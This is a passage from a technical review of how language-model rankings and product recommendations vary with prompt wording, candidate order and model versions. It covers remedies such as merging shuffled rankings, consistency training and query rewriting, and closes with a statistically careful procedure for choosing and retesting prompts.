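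Qin and colleagues also checked whether distances between final hidden states lead to the same conclusions. In 15 pairs of models, the instruction-trained version had the shorter distance in nine and the longer distance in six, although nearly all instruction-trained models had lower IPS. They conclude that distance is too crude to measure sensitivity. Their conclusion depends partly on IPS being right, and raw distances are not comparable between models whose hidden states differ in length. The result is a fair reason not to use distance alone, but it does not test Liu and Chu's limit, which also includes the gradient.

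### What remains unexplained

None of these studies measures a product ranking. Their main experiments measure the probability of a known correct answer, which can fall a long way without another answer overtaking it.

A more relevant measurement would follow the gap between two brands. If their names begin with tokens A and B, a change of wording alters the gap between their logits by

*change in gap = (w_A − w_B) · (h₁ − h₀)*

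This follows from the formula for the logits, so it needs no first-order approximation at the final layer. Researchers could calculate it for "best CRM" and "top CRM" just before an open model names its first product. They could then swap hidden states between the two prompts, layer by layer, to find where the difference arises. If two brand names start with the same token, researchers would need to compare them at a later token. They would also need separate measurements for later places in the list.

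Researchers also have not settled why training produces models that respond to wording in this way. Liu and Chu suggest that a model learns each wording separately and so does not learn all of them equally well. Lin and colleagues point instead to words and brands that often appear together in training text. Both explanations could be true, but neither study trained models with and without the proposed cause. A researcher could test the second explanation by training two small models on texts that differ only in how often "reliable" appears near one brand's name, then comparing how the word affects that brand's rank.

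## Ways to make a ranking steadier and what tests of them show

The operator of a ranking system can average over many answers, have the model compare fewer candidates at a time, standardise the question before the search, or train the model to answer reworded questions consistently. Each of these methods addresses only some causes of instability. Raising a model's reasoning effort did little in the audits, and cleaning documents or stating criteria mainly guards against sellers' text. Most of the tests measure the effect of candidate order rather than wording, so they are only indirect evidence about one-word changes.

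### Averaging over wordings and runs

Suppose an operator wants to know how often an assistant mentions a brand. The operator writes *m* wordings of the question and runs each one *n* times. The variance of the average mention rate is

*variance = σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (mn)*

where *σ_b* is the standard deviation of the brand's true mention rate between wordings, and *σ_w²* is the average variance between runs of one wording. Extra runs reduce only the part due to chance, while extra wordings reduce both parts.

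Take a brand with an average mention rate of 0.5 and a standard deviation between wordings of 0.2. A single answer either mentions the brand or doesn't, so the total variance of one answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between wordings account for 0.2² = 0.04 of this, which leaves 0.21 for chance. With a budget of 60 runs, the standard error depends heavily on how the operator divides them:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
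|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.06 |

A million runs of one wording would still leave a standard error of 0.20. Sixty wordings with one run each give the smallest error, but the operator can't separate the effect of wording from chance. Twenty wordings with three runs each are nearly as precise and let the operator estimate both.

The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample of what users type, which may not be true of twenty paraphrases that a language model wrote in one style. The average can also hide a real difference between requests. A standard deviation of 0.2 could arise because half of the questions mention a small firm, for which the brand's rate is 0.7, and half mention a bank, for which it is 0.3. The average of 0.5 would describe neither group of buyers, so the operator should report the two rates separately.

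### Merging several rankings

To show users a steadier list, an operator has to combine several lists into one. Suppose an assistant collects five answers and shows only the brands that appear in at least three. If the answers are independent, a brand with an 80% mention rate makes the final list 94% of the time, one with a 20% rate makes it 6% of the time, and one with a 50% rate still makes it half the time. Merging therefore helps least with the brands closest to the cut-off, which were already the least stable. It also reduces only the variation among the five answers, so if all five prompts use the shopper's exact words, the effect of those words remains.

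Permutation self-consistency applies this idea to candidate order. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, shuffled the candidates, had the model rank each shuffled list, and merged the results. The merged ranking is the one that minimises

*Σᵢ d(σᵢ, σ)*

where *σᵢ* is the model's ranking of the *i*-th shuffled list, *σ* is a possible merged ranking, and *d* counts the pairs of items that the two put in opposite orders. If three runs give A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C, the merged ranking is A-B-C, which disagrees with the other two on one pair each.

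With 20 shuffled lists per query, GPT-4's nDCG@10 on one set of web searches rose from 0.609 to 0.649, and GPT-3.5's from 0.610 to 0.615. RankVicuna, whose training already included shuffled lists, barely improved on average. Five lists gave about two-thirds of the benefit of 20. The calls can run in parallel, so using more lists mainly adds expense rather than waiting time. Raising the temperature to get more varied rankings made little difference to quality.

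Tang and colleagues also prove that the merged ranking approaches the true one as the number of lists grows, provided that every list gets some pair right and its other errors are random. This assumption is reasonable for errors caused by position. It does not hold when a language model favours a famous brand wherever the brand appears in the list, because every list then contains the same error and merging keeps it.

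These scores measure relevance. The best comparison of stability is in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026). The researchers shuffled lists of 25 films or books 20 times each, had three small open models rank every shuffled list, and compared the rankings. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B on films. The hit rate is the share of lists with at least one relevant film in the top five. The last column converts the reported rank correlation into the share of film pairs that appear in opposite orders in the rankings from two shuffles. For random rankings, this share would be 50%.

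| Method | Model calls per list | Hit rate | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | 0.556 | 18% |
| Merge three shuffled rankings | 3 | 0.548 | 13% |
| Pick the best film, remove it, reshuffle, repeat | 25 | 0.563 | 9% |
| STELLA, which corrects for measured position bias | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.592 | 44% |

STELLA found relevant films most often but was by far the least stable method. The same pattern held for all three models, on both films and books. STELLA also gave items in every input position about the same chance of reaching the top five, so a method can remove the average advantage of a position and still produce a different list every time.

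Merging doesn't always improve the result either. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, tested whether merging four orders brought the balance between popular and less popular items closer to a relevance-based target. Merging moved the balance closer to the target on a set of film ratings but further from it on KuaiRec, another recommendation dataset, with both models tested.

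Du also examined saving money by ranking the candidates in two orders and paying for more only if the two disagree. Disagreement between the two orders poorly predicted disagreement among four new ones, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.28. The correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four included the original two, so an operator who tested the plan on overlapping data would have thought it worked.

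### Comparing pairs, small sets or single items

Showing a model fewer candidates at once leaves fewer positions that can bias its ranking. In *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025), a model ranked the features of two datasets 20 times, either by writing out the whole order or by comparing pairs. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.85 for pairs and 0.62 for whole lists with five features, and 0.77 and 0.69 with seven. But comparing every pair takes 10 calls for five items and 21 for seven, while a whole list takes one. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of calls and merge the whole lists into one ranking.

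Pairwise judgements can also be circular. A model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits all three answers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that this happens more often when items are close in quality, and *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites studies that link it to smaller models and subjective tasks. Similar products are close in quality, and choosing among them is subjective. Counting each item's wins over all pairs would at least show the circle as a tie. Operators often use sorting algorithms to make fewer model calls, but these algorithms skip many of the comparisons and, as *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) points out, work best when preferences are not circular. When preferences are circular, the final order can depend on which pair the algorithm compares first.

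Comparing candidates in small sets is a compromise. ListT5, the reranker that lost only 0.4 points when Yoon and colleagues shuffled its candidates, compares five passages at a time in a knockout tournament. When it keeps one winner per group, 100 candidates need 20 comparisons in the first round, four in the second and one in the final. To find the runner-up, the software removes the winner and replays only the three comparisons on its path. Finding the top ten this way takes about 52 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

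Small sets do not guarantee stability. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) instead showed the model all the remaining candidates at each step, and reversing their order lowered nDCG@10 by as much as 0.131. Merging two rankings improved the score but raised the number of comparisons from 50 to 100.

In *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), a model that chose among listed passages scored 0.787 on a set of scientific claims when the passages came in the search engine's order and 0.657 when they came in random order. The search engine's ranking scored 0.679, so the model made the ranking worse when the passages were shuffled. Pointwise scoring avoids this dependence on order but requires one call per passage.

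Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, get a similar effect in a single call. Their system, InvariRank, puts all the candidates in one prompt but blocks the model from using one candidate's text when it scores another. It also numbers the tokens so that every candidate appears to directly follow the user's history. For Llama 3.2 3B on films, the correlation between rankings from different shuffles was 0.99, against 0.89 with ordinary training. Relevance (nDCG@10) fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.817. The largest loss was for Mistral 7B on books, from 0.462 to 0.417.

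InvariRank prevents the model from weighing one product against another, though that comparison is the main reason to put them in the same prompt. The operator also needs access to the model's internals. Neither InvariRank nor pointwise scoring protects against changes in the wording of the question or the instructions, which every candidate still shares.

### Rewriting the question before the search

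If "best CRM" and "top CRM" fetch different pages, an operator can have a model rewrite both into one standard query before the search. The final prompt, which produces the ranking, still contains the shopper's original words unless the operator replaces them there too. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, traces search engines' practice of modifying queries to a 1971 method called relevance feedback and notes that researchers have long known it can make results worse.

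Kotte asked the 8-billion-parameter Ministral to make queries from three collections clearer without changing their intent. Averaged over four search set-ups, nDCG@10 fell by 9.0% on financial questions, rose by 5.1% on questions about COVID-19 and hardly changed on scientific claims. The COVID-19 result comes from only 50 queries, and its statistical significance is marginal after correction for multiple tests.

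The examples suggest that rewriting a query helps when it brings the wording closer to the documents' vocabulary and hurts when it moves the wording further away. A question about whether someone could "transfer" stock into a retirement account became a question about how to "rollover" stock. The relevant document used only "transfer", and the query's score fell from 1.0 to 0. In the COVID-19 collection, replacing "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", the more common name in the documents, raised a query's score from 0.32 to 0.87.

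An instruction to keep technical terms and add no new constraints reduced the share of financial queries harmed by rewriting from 35% to 24%. Kotte also tried to predict which rewrites would do harm and skip them. This was not reliably better than no rewriting, even with information about the correct documents, which a working system would not have. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting tends to help weaker search models and hurt stronger ones, so rewriting may become less useful as search improves.

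Both studies measure relevance, not whether different wordings lead to the same results. To test stability, researchers could run many paraphrases of one question through the rewriter and count how many become the same query. There is reason to doubt that a language model would do well, because its output also depends on wording, and Kotte ran the rewriter at a temperature of 0.7, which adds further variation. A fixed table that replaces "top" with "best" would be consistent but would cover only the words that someone had thought to include.

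Even perfect rewriting only picks one wording for everyone. If a brand does better with "best CRM" than with "top CRM", standardising on "best" gives it that advantage with every shopper. The list is steadier, but the choice of "best" was arbitrary, and the error that used to vary between shoppers is now the same for all of them. Rewriting can also remove a requirement or add one the user didn't state. In one of Kotte's examples, the rewriter added "in e-commerce platforms" to a question about personal finance, and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.

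### Training for consistent answers

Training moves the cost from every query to a single job beforehand. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained rerankers to give each passage the same score in any order. During training, the model scores the same passages in two random orders. The training objective penalises errors in the scores from one order, measured against a teacher model's scores, and adds a penalty for disagreement:

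*loss = error + λ × variance of each passage's score between orders*

The number *λ* sets the weight of the disagreement penalty. Without the error term, the model could satisfy the objective by giving every passage the same score.

They then applied a cut-off to the scores to decide which passages to keep, as an operator would, and measured the overlap between the sets kept under different orders. The table gives averages over 18 collections for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

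| Version | Orders per query | nDCG@10 | Jaccard similarity of kept sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 0.370 | 0.44 |
| Untrained, scores averaged | 10 | 0.465 | 0.71 |
| Trained on one order | 1 | 0.449 | 0.66 |
| Trained on shuffled orders | 1 | 0.455 | 0.76 |
| Trained with the disagreement penalty | 1 | 0.459 | 0.84 |

The three trained versions differ by only 0.010 in relevance but by 0.18 in overlap, so measuring relevance alone would have missed the difference in overlap. One call to the model trained with the penalty gave steadier sets than ten calls to the untrained one. That training run took about 90 hours of GPU time, which an operator with many queries would soon save by making fewer calls. But when the task was to pick the best and worst of several chatbot responses, ten averaged calls to the untrained model were slightly steadier.

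The trained model's rankings stayed steadier when Frohmann and colleagues replaced one candidate in the pool, an irrelevant change it had not seen in training, but not when they renamed the labels attached to the passages. Training a model against changes of order therefore doesn't guarantee stable rankings when a word changes.

To make a model steadier across different wordings, the training has to include paraphrases. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* describes a method that gives the model six paraphrases of each question, collects four answers to each, and rewards an answer for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases. Where a correct answer exists, the model also earns a reward for accuracy. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with documents retrieved separately for each paraphrase.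 Agreement is a judge model's score for whether two answers convey the same information.

| Questions | Agreement before | After | Exactly correct before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 91% | 56% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 63% | 74% | 37% | 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66% | 78% | 28% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48% | 72% | 8% | 23% |

Results on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, show two limits of training the model. First, training left the search step as sensitive to wording as before. The trained model's answers agreed 93% of the time when every paraphrase came with the same documents, about 20 points more than with separate searches. Second, most of the answers that agreed were wrong. Only 23% were exactly correct, or 25% under a looser rule that accepts the right answer anywhere in the text.

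Some of the gain in agreement comes from better answers, since a model that is right every time is also consistent. In a test on TriviaQA with a smaller model, training for accuracy alone gave 75.0% agreement, and adding the consistency reward raised it to 81.8%. On open-ended questions, which are closer to product advice, the method trained the model without using correct answers. Agreement rose from 63% to 73% on one set, where judged accuracy rose by 4 points, and from 53% to 59% on another, where judged accuracy fell by 2 points.

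It is unclear whether an explicit reward for consistency is necessary. In Frohmann and colleagues' experiment, training on shuffled lists without the penalty achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in order sensitivity. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, found that adding a consistency term to training on varied wordings had no measurable benefit. Varied wordings are simpler to add, so an operator could reasonably start with them.

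*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the model's own majority answer across wordings as the training target, so the correct answers don't need to be known. Agreement improved on 11 datasets and on prompt formats left out of training. The majority answer is often right for factual questions, but for product recommendations it would probably be the best-known brand, and training on it could make smaller brands disappear from the answers.

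Someone also has to decide which requests count as the same. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, accepts that much of a model's usefulness comes from inferring things about the user and responding accordingly. A model trained to treat "CRM" and "AI CRM" alike would give very steady rankings but ignore the buyer's request for AI. The robot study checked for this kind of failure. After training the robot on varied wordings, the researchers gave it the wrong instruction and counted how often it completed the original task anyway. It did so in only 2.8% of trials, compared with 2.4% before the training, so it was still following the words. The equivalent check for a shopping assistant would add a real requirement to the question after training and confirm that the list changes.

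## Choosing a prompt when prompt scores are unstable

Prompt engineering usually means writing several prompts, scoring each on a set of test questions and keeping the highest-scoring one. For example, a developer might score 20 versions of a reranker's instructions against human relevance judgements. This search is worthwhile if changes in wording can move scores by several points. But scores also vary with the choice of test questions and from one run to the next, so the top prompt may have scored best by chance.

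### How often the best prompt changes

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested the small open models Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote 20 prompts for MMLU and 20 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each test they drew five random subsets of 50 questions, five of 100 and five of 200, and ranked the prompts on every subset. They ran all 20 prompts on the same questions each time and used greedy decoding, so only the choice of questions was meant to vary.

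The table averages the results over the six combinations of model and test.

| Questions per subset | Rank correlation between subsets | Pairs of subsets with the same winner | Different winners in five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 13% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 25% | 3.2 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 18% | 3.5 |

Larger subsets made the overall ranking more stable but did little to show which prompt was best. Even with 200 questions, the same prompt ranked first in both subsets only 18% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The fall from 25% to 18% is probably chance, because each figure comes from only 60 overlapping comparisons. Du and colleagues explain that weak prompts stay near the bottom on every subset, which keeps the correlation high, while several strong prompts are close together at the top.

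If the top prompts really are almost equally good, picking the wrong one does little harm. It would be a bigger mistake to copy the top-scoring prompt's wording into other prompts as if the test had shown that this wording works better.

### Choosing by the lower confidence bound

Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound:

*LCB = average score − z × σ / √K*

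Here *K* is the number of subsets, *σ* is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores across them, and *z* sets the size of the penalty for unsteady scores. They used *z* = 1. Suppose two prompts have these accuracies on five subsets:

| Prompt | Scores (%) | Average | σ | LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 60, 78, 58, 79 | 71.0 | 11.0 | 66.1 |
| B | 70, 69, 71, 70, 70 | 70.0 | 0.7 | 69.7 |

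The rule picks prompt B even though prompt A has the better average. This makes sense for a developer who wants to avoid a bad result, though A is still the better guess for someone who cares only about average accuracy. The data barely separate the two prompts, since A's one-point lead has a standard error of 4.7 points.

To test the rule, the researchers chose a prompt using four subsets and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this with each subset held out in turn. Across 18 combinations of model, test and subset size, the rule did better than choosing by average score in six, worse in four and the same in eight. It scored about 0.4 points higher on average. The paper says that the rule "consistently improves or matches" the average on GSM8K, but it did worse there in two of nine cases.

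Most of the benefit came from Qwen on GSM8K, where the rule raised accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2% with 50 questions and from 31.1% to 35.0% with 200. Those runs are hard to interpret because, with 200 questions, the held-out scores had a standard deviation of about 14 to 16 points. That is more than four times what the random choice of questions should produce, so something else probably varied too. The rule takes little work and does little harm, but these results are weak evidence that it helps.

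### Why the winner looks better than it is

As with synonym swaps, picking the best of many results favours lucky ones, so the winning prompt's score tends to overstate its accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If 20 prompts were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would score about 5.6 points above its true accuracy on average. On new questions, the error is as likely to lower the prompt's score as to raise it, so its apparent lead disappears on average.

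Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The researchers also tested the prompts on 600 questions not used for choosing. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

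They found the same problem with GEPA, a program that has a language model rewrite prompts and keeps the ones with the best validation scores. The table shows its results with 16 validation questions.

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on the validation questions (points) | Gain on the 600 fresh questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions, simple prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Classifying banking queries, simple prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
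| GSM8K, simple prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Classifying questions, already optimised prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Classifying banking queries, already optimised prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

Testing on even a small set of unused questions makes the reported gain more accurate. When Hu and Tang scored the starting prompt and a late version on 64 such questions, the reported gain was no longer overstated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which they estimate would take a few hundred questions.

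Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules tested for accepting a new prompt reliably beat keeping whichever prompt scored higher. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on the question-classification task, because it rejected good prompts along with those that had scored well by chance.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, report a smaller effect on mathematics and law questions. Across 11 open models and two methods of searching for prompts, the winning prompt's score was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. That reference is an average over all the shortlisted prompts, and it gives a prompt that scores 5 points higher only about 5% more weight. Some of this gap is therefore the winner's real advantage over the rest of the shortlist.

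### Estimating many prompts' scores cheaply

Scoring 100 prompts on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take 1.4 million answers. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, collects a small share of these and estimates the rest. Its simplest version gives each prompt *i* a strength *θᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty *βⱼ*:

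*probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))*

If a prompt's strength equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the strength is 1 higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%. Answers collected with any prompt help estimate a question's difficulty for all prompts, so each prompt needs few answers of its own. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the spread of scores across 100 prompts from about as many answers as it takes to test two prompts in full.

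The spread of scores across prompts can be more useful than knowing which prompt scored best. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance and the 5th percentile as what a user with no skill at prompting might get, although estimating the 5th percentile takes more answers than estimating the median. The simplest version of their method also assumes that a prompt which is better on one question is better on all of them, so it would miss a prompt that helps with hard questions and hurts on easy ones.

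More recent work concentrates on finding a good prompt within a fixed budget. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) covers choices with several goals, such as a summary's quality and its brevity. BudgetAPO, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, first scores the starting prompt on 16 questions to see how much the scores vary. It then sets the number of test questions to

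*s = (σ / τ)²*

where *σ* is the standard deviation between questions and *τ* is the standard error it will accept, normally 10 points. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, *σ* was about 48 points, which gives 23 questions. A standard error of 10 points is large, and 13% of the prompts BudgetAPO rewrote scored more than a point below the starting prompt on a separate test. The method is a cheap way to search for a prompt, but its search scores can't establish how good that prompt is.

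### Whether a prompt keeps its advantage on the next model

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two prompts fixed while they changed the model version. Both prompts have a model grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. One, UMBRELA, asks for the grade directly, while the other, EXAM, has the model check whether the passage answers a list of questions. These are the results on the 2019 web-search queries for one update:

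| Measure | Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades identical to the human grade | UMBRELA | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| | EXAM | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| Correlation with human grades | UMBRELA | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| | EXAM | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The better prompt changed from UMBRELA to EXAM when measured by exact agreement, but UMBRELA stayed ahead when measured by correlation. A new model that grades more harshly throughout could lose many exact matches without changing the order of passages much. That order matters more for a reranker than exact grades do, so its developer might reasonably have kept UMBRELA. The change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was less disruptive, with only 2.3% of UMBRELA's grades going from right to wrong.

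The wording of a prompt can affect how well it works after a model update. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested prompts across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most results stayed about the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. A developer who needs a ranking to be based partly on price should therefore say so in the prompt, even if the current model already uses price without being told.

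Moving a prompt to a different company's model is a harder test. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts for chess puzzles and then tried them on other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that most improved the model it was optimised for lowered accuracy on five of the other seven. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% when prompts moved between models.

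A tuned prompt often keeps some of its benefit on a new model, but the developer can't count on it. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), an update can make individual answers worse even when it raises average accuracy, and no single signal predicts which answers will get worse.

### Whether careful wording is worth the effort

Some gains from better prompts persist on new questions. BudgetAPO's prompts beat "You are a helpful assistant" by an average of 4.5 points over 105 runs, and GEPA's gain of 19.2 points on classifying questions also persisted. But in the chess study, six optimisation methods produced no significant gain for four of the eight models. Many reported gains were also measured with one wording on a small test, where an improvement of several points may be noise.

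The starting prompt explains much of this disagreement. When Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5 4B improve a one-sentence prompt, the first round of rewriting produced at least 90% of the final gain. After that, only 7% of rewrites on one task and 20% on the other were improvements. Replacing a vague prompt with one that states the task properly is usually worth the effort, but choosing between two competent prompts that differ by a synonym is much less likely to improve results, and a small test can't show whether it has.

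### A procedure for testing prompts

1. **Fix the task set first.** Collect several hundred real requests and decide how to score the answers. Set aside about half of the requests for the final check. For a listwise reranker, prepare each candidate list in several orders.

2. **Vary the wording.** Include the current prompt, a few substantially different ones, and two or three close rewordings of each. Read the rewordings, because automatic synonym swaps can change the meaning, as they did to the technical terms in the test questions of Kostić and colleagues.

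3. **Repeat the runs.** Give every prompt the same requests, several times each, at the temperature that users will get. The repeats of the current prompt provide the rerun baseline.

4. **Report the spread.** For each prompt, give the average, the worst result among its close rewordings, and the standard error of its difference from the current prompt, calculated request by request. If two prompts differ in correctness on 15% of requests, that standard error is about 2.7 points with 200 requests and 1.6 with 600. For product lists, also record how often the top item changes.

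5. **Check the winner on the reserved requests.** Score only the winner and the current prompt, and report this gain instead of the one from the search. If the difference is within about two standard errors, keep whichever prompt is simpler.

6. **Retest after every model update.** Save the old answers, run the same requests on the new version and compare them one by one. Include the runner-up prompts, since one of them may now be better. Repeated runs matter here too: *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites tests on open models in which a single run missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed.
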